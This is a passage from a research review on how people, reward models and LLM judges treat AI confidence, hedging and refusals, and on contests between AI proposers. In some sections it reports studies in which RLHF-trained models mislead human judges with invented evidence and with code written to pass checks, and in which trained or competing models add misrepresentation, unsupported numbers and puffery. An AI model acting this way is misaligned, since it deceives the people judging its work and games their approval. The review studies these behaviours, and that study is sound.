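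Zhou and colleagues say participants relied too much on the overconfident Marvin, because they followed 81% of the strengtheners in the early rounds when only 66% of those answers were right. But this may have been reasonable under the scoring rule. Following an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right earns a third of a point on average, while looking it up earns nothing, so a participant who didn't know the capital did best by following every strengthener. Ten right and five wrong answers came with strengtheners, and five wrong ones came with hedges, so that strategy gives the correct decision in 75% of rounds, almost exactly the rate participants achieved.

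Participants in the overconfident setting relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, although those answers were all wrong. If that rate applied to the last 30 rounds, relying on hedged answers would account for about a third of participants' mistakes in those rounds. The rest would come from looking up answers that Marvin had given confidently and correctly. That would mean the lasting damage was mostly lost trust in an AI system that had become more trustworthy.

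This reflects better on the judges than the usual summary of the experiment does, since it suggests that they do punish confident errors. Human eyewitnesses likewise lost credibility when a confident claim proved wrong. But the judges were late to punish Marvin's errors, and they lost points themselves by doubting good answers. They also had no rival to Marvin to turn to.

The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying. That may also have excluded some who tried but never learned to read the phrases. "Lasting" here means 30 rounds in one sitting, with the truth revealed after each one. The hospital manager would need 50 weekends to get the same training.

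Overconfidence can still mislead people when an AI states its confidence as a number. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), an AI helper gave some participants its confidence along with its decision. When the decision was wrong, they were more likely to follow it if the stated confidence was too high than if it was calibrated. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for miscalibrated confidence. Participants predicted whether an AI system was right from its stated confidence alone, and for one group the system was more often right when it reported low confidence. This design isolates learning, but it doesn't test which system participants would choose.

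### When the AI declines to answer

An AI system can also refuse a question it can't answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how 599 participants in the United States reacted to such refusals. The researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a right answer and a deliberately wrong one to each of 36 general questions. Each participant judged responses to 18 of the questions. Depending on the participant's group, the AI refused none, two or four of the 18, with or without a short reason.

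Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. They rated right answers about 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and were about 0.75 points more satisfied with them. They were far less satisfied with refusals, which scored 1.94 points lower than right and wrong answers combined. This implies that refusals scored about 1.6 points lower than wrong answers. The satisfaction gap between right answers and refusals was therefore roughly three times the gap between right and wrong answers.

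Giving a reason for refusing raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but made no significant difference when the AI refused four times. Even with reasons, two refusals in 18 responses slightly lowered average satisfaction compared with never refusing, though half of the answers from the system that never refused were wrong.

Nobody in this experiment had to act on an answer, so a wrong one did no harm. A refusal, unlike a hedged answer, also gives the reader nothing to use, so the result shows that people value having an answer, which isn't quite the same as valuing confidence.

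When participants rated the AI system as a whole, the refusals made no significant difference. A hospital choosing a supplier after months of use might therefore forgive an AI system that sometimes declines to forecast, but a manager comparing two responses probably wouldn't. Since RLHF usually trains on comparisons between individual responses, it would reflect the manager's reaction rather than the hospital's.

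Participants rated the definite answers of the AI that sometimes refused no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that never refused, even though declining hard questions could suggest that it was surer of the ones it answered. By contrast, Palmeira and Heath's human advisors seemed more expert when they varied their confidence from one prediction to the next. Perhaps two or four refusals in 18 were too few for participants to notice a pattern.

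Nahar and colleagues also measured how much each participant disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it most gave higher overall ratings to the system that never refused. They were also somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who were comfortable with uncertainty.

### The same answer with and without a hedge

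Most of these experiments let accuracy vary along with confidence, or leave out the answer. Hosking and colleagues' cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer errors. No answer followed the opening phrases in the first Marvin game or in Rathi and colleagues' version. In the 50-round game, the wording depended on whether Marvin was right. Nahar and colleagues compared right answers, wrong answers and no answer. These designs can show what people infer from wording and how they cope when it misleads them, but not whether they favor the more confident of two equally good answers.

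One of the five studies of wording and refusals discussed here keeps the answer fixed and changes only the message around it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes pieces and an AI system, GPT-4.1, picks them from a set of 24 and places them. Only the person can see the target pattern, and only the AI can see the available pieces. If the person asks for "the pink piece" and there are two, the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has done as asked.

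The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom. For each move, participants estimated the chance that the AI had picked the right piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move or do something else, such as ask the AI to check. About 42 people saw each version of the messages. The moves were the same in every version, and 36% of them were right.

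The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. It counts accepting a right move or questioning a wrong one as a good decision.

| What participants saw | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 86 | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message plus a description of the piece | 86 | 79% | 57% | 56% |
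| Description, plus hedges on wrong moves only | 59 | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, plus hedges when the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 57 | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 83 | 65% | 30% | 68% |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. When the messages described the piece but sounded just as confident, participants were much better at telling right moves from wrong ones, because they could compare the description with what they had asked for. This is encouraging for plans, because a proposer can also give details for the judge to check.

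The hedges in the third row helped further. Acceptance of the wrong moves that carried a hedge fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be due to chance. But the researchers used the correct answers to place the hedges, so no right move carried one. The result shows how useful a hedge would be if a proposer could already identify its wrong moves.

In the fourth row, the researchers based the hedges on information that the AI could have had. They asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were spread over many pieces. Of the 42 moves hedged this way, 29 (69%) were wrong and 13 were right, so hedged moves were wrong only slightly more often than moves overall (64%). Adding the hedge still lowered acceptance of the right moves from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves fell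 from 57% to 41%, a drop that could be due to chance.

People were less willing to accept the same answer when it came with a hedge, and the drop was at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. The figure for right answers comes from only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test. Still, this comparison is the closest thing here to a direct test, and it favors the proposer that doesn't hedge.

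Kim and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of first-person hedges in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to Nahar and colleagues, these hedges reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. People reacted the same way to human advisors who said "I am not sure, but" in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. Whether lower reliance is an improvement depends on which answers people stop relying on, as the third and fourth rows of the table illustrate.

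A model's answers can hide uncertainty that it is able to report, a problem reflected in the title of a paper by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the puzzle game, when Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for its estimates, it gave the pieces it had placed an average 55% chance of being correct, and 53% were. On a harder set of moves, people who read its ordinary messages put the chance at 78%, but only 36% were correct. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in only 3.5% of turns. Among newer models, GPT-5 asked in 16.7% and GPT-5.5 in 6.2%.

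Asking the model for its estimate and showing it to the judge would have closed much of that gap on average. It would not have helped her decide which moves to reject, because on the harder set the model's estimates were no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

None of these experiments had people choose between a confident and a hedged AI answer of equal accuracy, but the puzzle results allow a guess at how often each would win. In those results, hedging lowered acceptance from 57% to 41%, from 59% to 34% and from 87% to 49%. If a hedge lowers the odds of acceptance by the same factor whether the alternative is to question the move or to take a rival's answer, the unhedged answer would win between about 66% and 87% of the time. That range includes the 73% that the earlier model of two rivals gives for a claim ten points higher.

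The guess could easily be too high. Seeing the two answers together might make a reader wonder how the confident proposer can be so sure, and Gaertig and Simmons's participants often preferred the human advisor who gave odds. The puzzle game provides slight evidence of this effect. When the researchers hedged some of the wrong moves, participants also accepted fewer of the unhedged wrong ones, 37% instead of 51%. But when the hedges were based on the AI's own estimates, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%.

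A test that resembles choosing a plan would also have to prevent people from looking up the answer, which Marvin's players did whenever he sounded unsure.

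## What preference records and reward models favour

The puzzle game results suggested that an unhedged answer would usually beat an equally accurate hedged one. Preference data, in which the compared responses may also differ in accuracy and length, suggests a much smaller advantage for unhedged answers.

### How rarely a hedge decides the choice

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges and strengtheners in four datasets that developers used to train a reward model for OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The table gives the share of texts that contained each.

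| Texts that contain | Among chosen texts | Among rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. In a thousand comparisons, about 50 of the rejected texts and 45 of the chosen ones contain a hedge. Texts with a hedge were chosen 47% of the time, and texts with a strengthener 48% of the time. Zhou and colleagues had expected more strengtheners among the chosen texts, but found slightly fewer.

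They also compared the three kinds of text directly. People chose plain text 9% more often than either text with a strengthener or hedged text, and they chose hedged text 8% less often than text with a strengthener. If these figures are differences in percentage points, a 9% gap means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, not toward certainty. They seem right that people don't favour certainty, but their claim about uncertainty needs a qualification, because expressions of certainty counted against an answer as much as hedges did when the alternative was a plain statement. To win approval, a proposer would do best to say nothing about its confidence.

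Hedged text may also lose because it is less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of the answers with hedges. Suppose a judge ignores tone and sees one answer of each kind. If she picks the right one when only one is right, and otherwise tosses a coin, she will pick the answer with the strengthener about 60% of the time. In the preference data, people picked it about 54% of the time. The exam answers came from different models, and the judges in the datasets couldn't always tell what was right, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the records don't show that people penalize hedges more than accuracy would justify.

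### What distinguishes the winning response

Counting phrases finds only the ones researchers thought to look for. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used a method that doesn't need a list. For each pair of responses, they turned each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted one set from the other. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that rewrites complicated data as a combination of a few features, on the differences. It had 32 features available for each dataset and used about four to describe each pair.

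These features start out as unlabeled numbers. To interpret each one, the researchers asked GPT-5 to describe the difference in five pairs where the feature was strong, which gave descriptions such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applied each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only the descriptions that matched the feature better than chance. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

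They report the result as a change in win rate. A change of −14 points means, roughly, that the response showing more of the feature wins 43% of the time and the other response wins 57%. The table lists the features closest to confidence in five of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
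| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

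The datasets disagree partly because they record different people's judgments on different tasks. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset of judgments about which replies were more helpful or less harmful. The Reddit data uses upvotes to compare comments written by people, so it provides little direct evidence about AI answers. PRISM's organizers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants disliked a model that took a firm side, but less than one that wouldn't discuss the subject.

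An example from Community Alignment shows why a qualified answer needn't lose. The responses were about the level of language skill employers expect, and one said an intermediate level was enough for most jobs but senior or research posts might require an advanced one. The annotator liked that distinction and complained that another response was "too strict". The qualification was informative, like telling the hospital manager "about 60%" rather than "it's hard to say".

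The 12-point gain for optimism is less relevant to choosing between plans than it first appears. In the fuller tables of the paper's first version, released under the same title, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the feature as omitting "social and systemic critique". Someone who asks for travel tips and would rather not read about injustice doesn't necessarily want a planner to hide the risk of delay.

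Those tables also help separate the effect of caution from the effect of not answering. In the LMArena data, the win rate fell further when responses gave less of an answer. Asking clarifying questions or giving caveats before answering lowered it by 4 points, cautious and noncommittal framing with disclaimers and hypotheticals lowered it by 21, and refusing lowered it by 31.

The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection, so its 14-point penalty could come mostly from deflection. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, has the closest measure of hedging alone. There, hedging and tentative language raised the win rate by 3 points compared with direct, assertive statements, though a difference that small may be due to chance. In the same dataset, a definitive answer gained 9 points over one that hedged or refused.

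Even the 14-point penalty is small compared with the effect assumed in the earlier model of two rivals. In that model, with $k = 10$, a proposer could produce the same 57–43 split by claiming a chance of success less than three points higher than its rival's.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate people's choices and the numbers representing each text were unlikely to capture it. The results therefore don't show how people treat a confident answer that turns out to be wrong. They are also correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out, so an uncertain response may lose because it is vague or badly written rather than because it is uncertain.

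The features also explain some datasets much better than others. On HH-RLHF, their improvement over guessing was only 30% of a reward model's, so most of what drove those choices is not on the list.

### A small tilt and a large penalty

A reward model can learn to penalise hedged responses without learning why annotators rejected them. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, when the annotators wanted help wherever possible.

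Zhou and colleagues tested how the OpenAssistant reward model scored confidence. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Over 183 pairs, plain statements averaged a score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

Under the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 5.89 points means that a person would prefer the plain statement to the hedge 99.7% of the time. A person would prefer the strengthener to the hedge 94% of the time. In the data used to train this reward model, both shares were close to 54%.

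The comparison is an imperfect test of the reward model, which had learned from full texts rather than phrases with no capital city after them. It may have scored "I think it's" low because the phrase is an especially useless fragment. The order of the scores is still informative, since hedges scored lowest and plain statements scored higher than claims of certainty, as they did in people's choices.

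The language models that Zhou and colleagues accessed in 2023 show the same order of events. GPT-3 used more hedges than strengtheners both before and after instruction training, but the version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than hedges. LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal after instruction training and RLHF. This evidence is circumstantial because the versions may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that developers unintentionally introduced a penalty on hedging through preference data.

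If the data causes the problem, editing the data might fix it. Movva and colleagues tested this on another behavior, after finding that LMArena visitors often voted for harmful content over a refusal. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer.

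Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every comparison that a hedged response lost would teach the reward model to favour evasion, because many of those hedged responses deserved to lose. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar worry about introducing new biases. Anyone editing the data would first have to find the pairs in which the hedge was justified, which requires knowing how often such claims turn out to be true.

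### Identical answers with different numbers

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the stated certainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with reward models as judges. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test in which one response in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end. The scores were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction at the start explained the scale.

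When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave the higher reward to the copy with the higher number, whether the response was the good one or the bad one in its original pair. When the researchers attached a low number to the good response and a high number to the bad one, the reward models picked the bad one much more often than before.

This result answers the question about equal accuracy only for reward models, and it may not reflect a preference that people have. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no confidence scores, so the reward models can't have learned this preference directly from people choosing a 9 over a 2. They might have learned to score expressions of doubt lower in general, and applied that to the numbers. Or they might have treated the number as a grade, since text that ends in a high mark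 out of ten is usually about something good.

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. For the first, they retrained the reward model on four copies of each pair, so that both the good and the bad response appeared with a high and a low number. The training minimized

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{good},\text{high}) - R(\text{good},\text{low})\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{bad},\text{low}) - R(\text{bad},\text{high})\bigr)$$

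where $R$ is the reward and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The first term shrinks when a good response earns more with a high number, and the second when a bad response earns more with a low one.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The researchers remove the confidence statement, score the answer without it, and then calculate

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

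Here $\hat{r}$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average and the model claimed 90% confidence, the model gets a bonus of 0.8. If the answer scores one point below average, the same claim lowers the reward by 0.8, while a claim of 10% would have raised it by 0.8.

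They measured *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The table shows this error for Llama3-8B, a small open model, when it answered without working through the problem first.

| Training | Common-sense questions | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 20.8 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
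| Ordinary RLHF | 17.3 | 42.5 | 40.8 |
| RLHF that also scored stated confidence | 22.2 | 54.8 | 49.5 |
| Same, with the corrected reward model | 12.1 | 39.9 | 38.5 |
| Same, with the corrected calculation | 4.6 | 34.9 | 33.2 |

Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but calibration error fell slightly on these three tests. It rose when the model had to give confidence scores during training and the uncorrected reward model graded them. That makes their explanation more convincing, because the harm appeared where the reward model's bias toward high confidence scores could affect training.

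Both corrections reduced the error with little loss of accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, the corrected reward model cut the error by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Scores on general conversation tests stayed close to those of ordinary RLHF.

The corrected models' confidence scores were still a poor guide for a judge choosing between answers. On the common-sense questions, the model with an average error of only 4.6 points scored a right answer above a wrong one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the questions about misconceptions, it did no better than guessing. It had moved closer to giving every answer the same confidence.

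The second correction's formula is also flawed. Its bonus rises linearly with $s$, so a model that expects an above-average score gains most by claiming 100% confidence, however weak its reasons. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of scoring one point above average and a 40% chance of scoring one point below. The expected bonus is $0.4(s - 0.5)$, which is highest at $s = 1$. The quadratic scoring rule from the forecasting contests would have made 60% the best claim. Training evidently didn't push the models to that extreme, but a longer or more effective run might.

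The first correction relies on which response people preferred and the second on the reward model's score, so neither checks whether an answer is true. If people approve of a wrong answer, both teach the model to be confident about it.

Approval of wrong answers can increase during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the answers were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

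Confident wording was at most part of this. The models learned to back wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people were likely to run. A judge who ignored tone would still have been vulnerable to these tactics, which resemble the deceptive inflation in the software-installation example.

### When the judge is a model

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model compare or grade responses. Drexler's independent critics of plans could also be language models. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models used as judges penalize hedging in job interviews.

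Researchers collected 100 interview questions and paired each with two answers that had the same content. One stated it directly, and the other added phrases such as "I think", "perhaps" and "it seems". GPT-4o produced the variations, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. Seven language models then graded simulated interviews of ten questions each on a five-point scale and decided whether the candidate should advance. Each model did this 20 times with confident answers and 20 times with hedged ones.

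Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers averaged 2.610, which is 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is about how much higher the confident score is than the hedged one. All seven models graded the hedged answers lower, and candidates who hedged were more likely to be turned down.

Both models and human raters have recorded objections to style as faults in content. Kharchenko and colleagues read the models' explanations for 66 hedged interviews and 66 confident ones. They found criticism of missing detail in 60 of the hedged interviews and 53 of the confident ones, although the answers contained the same details. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' human raters reported too many factual errors in cautious text.

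An interviewer might reasonably prefer direct answers, since some jobs require clear communication, and a candidate who says "I think I led the project" gives the interviewer reason to doubt it. A gap of two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale is harder to defend, because it is enough to change who advances. The researchers tried three ways of reducing the bias, which narrowed the gap overall, but some models kept their original bias or became more biased.

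Job interviews have no answer key, so a judge can't check a hedge against the facts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges, including GPT-4o, on tasks where they could compare each answer with a reference. The judges still tended to mark down answers that expressed confidence or doubt, and marked down those with doubt more heavily. Strengtheners therefore brought no benefit with these judges or in the preference data.

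On this evidence, using models to screen plans for the hospital manager could increase the pressure on proposers not to express honest uncertainty. The human choices in preference data favour unhedged answers only slightly. But a model that grades thousands of plans applies any bias it has to all of them, and proposers trained against it have many chances to learn which wording it scores highly.

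### From the models of 2023 to those of 2026

Zhou and colleagues studied exam answers from models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and LLaMA-2, and Leng and colleagues trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. These results explain how overconfidence can enter a model, but they are out of date as a description of the models people use now. The most important changes since then are that many newer models reason at length before answering, and that developers have begun to reward them for admitting what they don't know.

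Reasoning seems to help models state their confidence more accurately. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to habits such as exploring alternatives and backtracking, which let a model revise its confidence as it works.

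Models have also become more willing to decline to answer. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, compare two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave slightly fewer right answers overall, but 46% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 24% for the older one. Ranking the models by number of right answers would put the older one first. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading leads models to keep guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making.

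They propose announcing a confidence threshold and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, so answering is better than declining on average only when the chance of being right is above 75%. This penalty doesn't require the judge to know the true chance, unlike the fixed penalties in the model of two rivals, because the proposer only has to decide whether to answer. But the judge learns less, since she can't tell an 80% answer from a 99% one.

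Training can also reward an exact figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a probability $q$ that it was right. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Under the ordinary reward, $c$, the average is 0.60 whatever confidence it states, so it has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the highest average reward is $p^2$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary training on right and wrong answers damaged calibration, while training that also scored stated confidence improved it substantially without lowering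 accuracy, including on kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on.

The tests of reasoning and calibration measure how a model responds when someone asks it for a probability or gives it credit for declining to answer, not whether it expresses doubt unprompted. In the puzzle game, GPT-5.5 asked for clarification less often than GPT-5 did, so newer models don't reliably volunteer more uncertainty. A hospital manager should therefore ask each AI system for a probability instead of waiting for one.

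Calibration training also requires known correct answers, which developers have for trivia and mathematics but rarely for plans. A developer could train a model to give honest odds on a million quiz questions and still have to rely on human approval to score its hospital plans. Whether the model would be as honest about its plans depends partly on how strongly that approval rewards overstated confidence.

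## Experiments in which AI systems compete, and how their plans turn out

When developers collect preference data, two responses compete for one person's approval, but the model that wrote them usually isn't told that it has a rival. Some recent experiments make the contest explicit. Others track how AI proposals turn out, or ask AI agents to forecast their own success.

### Training models to win customers and votes

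In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, including a girl from Kansas with a dog called Toto and an embittered Shakespearean actor known for a space series. For each product, candidate or article, the model in training wrote two messages, and each character commented on both and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained the model to produce the message that most characters preferred. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters'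 comments.

They then set each trained model against its untrained version on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for misconduct. It checked sales pitches for claims that would probably count as unfair or deceptive trade practices, and campaign statements and posts for numbers that weren't in the source. The table shows the results for text feedback, with wins given as percentage points above an even split.

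| Task | Model | Gain in wins | Misconduct checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Unsupported numbers | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Unsupported numbers | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Unsupported numbers | 1.7% | 4.8% |
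| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Unsupported numbers | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misconduct rose in five of the six rows, though from low levels. The paper's abstract describes the fifth row as "188.6% more disinformation", which is correct but sounds worse than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains from one training method or model with misconduct from another, so the table is more reliable.

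The sales results don't fit very well with El and Zou's description of the pattern as a bargain in which models give up honesty for success. After training, Llama made about 0.3 more misleading pitches per 100 and won 5.9 more. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate hardly changed.

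Most of the gain in sales must therefore have come from something that GPT-4o didn't flag, and one example suggests that it might be puffery. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material. After the simpler training, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The silicone claim is false or at least unsupported, but "high-quality materials" is puffery, which is easy to miss when checking for misrepresentation.

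El and Zou tested human judges only on sales. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether people fall for false claims, because at the rate in the table, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading.

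Some results changed when El and Zou replaced the characters with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose with both models and both methods. But unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The audience seems to affect what a model learns to exaggerate.

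This experiment shows what can happen when approval becomes the training signal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Both messages in each training pair came from the same model, and the instructions didn't mention a rival, so the setup was close to ordinary RLHF with a simulated audience. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would also have to train a model on ratings of single messages and compare the two models.

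### Telling agents that only one proposal can win

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) placed four AI agents (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) in a group discussion. The prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game in which an agent could win only if the evaluator adopted its proposal, and the loser would receive no benefits and face removal from the platform. It also made completing the task the first priority. For comparison, the same agents held discussions without the contest.

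A model then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on four behaviors: puffery, aggressiveness, incendiary tone and flattery. The average of the four scores is the *over-competition score*. Ma and colleagues define puffery as subjective, grandiose claims that nobody can check and that make a proposal or its author sound more valuable or authoritative. For any score above zero, the model had to quote the sentence that best illustrated the behavior.

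For tasks without a single right answer, Ma and colleagues also measured factuality. A program extracted the claims in each answer and searched Google for evidence. A model then rated each claim as false (0), partly true (0.5) or true (1). The table gives the results for four agents. The "fair judge" was another model that commented on the proposals after each round and scored them on the task.

| Task | Setting | Over-competition | Puffery | Aggressiveness | Factuality or accuracy |
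|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | Ordinary discussion | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| | Contest | 1.15 | 2.62 | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| | Contest with fair judge | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary discussion | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| | Contest | 1.18 | 1.80 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| | Contest with fair judge | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Questions with a checkable answer | Ordinary discussion | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
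| | Contest | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| | Contest with fair judge | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Of these tasks, the research proposals are most like plans, and they produced the most puffery. The same prompt had much less effect on questions with checkable answers. This fits the theory that competition does more harm where rivals can't prove each other wrong.

The overall score overstates how much the fair judge reduced puffery. On research proposals, the judge reversed 92% of the rise in aggressiveness but only 46% of the rise in puffery. Puffery remained more than twice as high as in ordinary discussion. As with human advisors, it is also hard to punish later. A hospital manager who asks AI systems for a polite, well-organized contest might still get proposals with a lot of praise for each plan.

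On the checkable questions, adding the fair judge halved accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard search questions require. The scoring instructions may also have contributed. The judge had no answer key, so it had to estimate each answer's accuracy. One of the four qualities it scored was how much confidence the answer showed, so an agent that followed the feedback could raise its score by sounding surer.

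Puffery on research proposals was slightly lower with ten competing agents (2.34) than with four (2.62). Agents in both groups were told that only one would win, which perhaps mattered more than the number of losers.

It isn't clear that puffery helped any model win. In a variant of the contest, the agents voted each round to eliminate the worst proposal, and no humans voted. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 had shown the most puffery in the basic essay contest, but in the essay debates with voting, Gemini won 31% and Grok won 8%, while o3 won 57%. Because the models differ in ability, we can't tell from these win rates how puffery affected Gemini's or Grok's results.

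The main reason for caution about these results is the prompt, which combined a rival, a prize for one winner and a threat of removal. Ma and colleagues didn't test these separately. A business that asks four AI systems for proposals wouldn't normally threaten them. The agents may also have taken the wording as a cue to write like contestants in a drama, which would make the results weak evidence of how they behave when they know only that someone is comparing offers. Another limitation is that a model did all the scoring. Puffery also differs from stated certainty, since an agent can call its proposal groundbreaking without giving it any particular chance of success.

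### Both debaters expect to win

Debates between models come closer to measuring stated certainty. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models from early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

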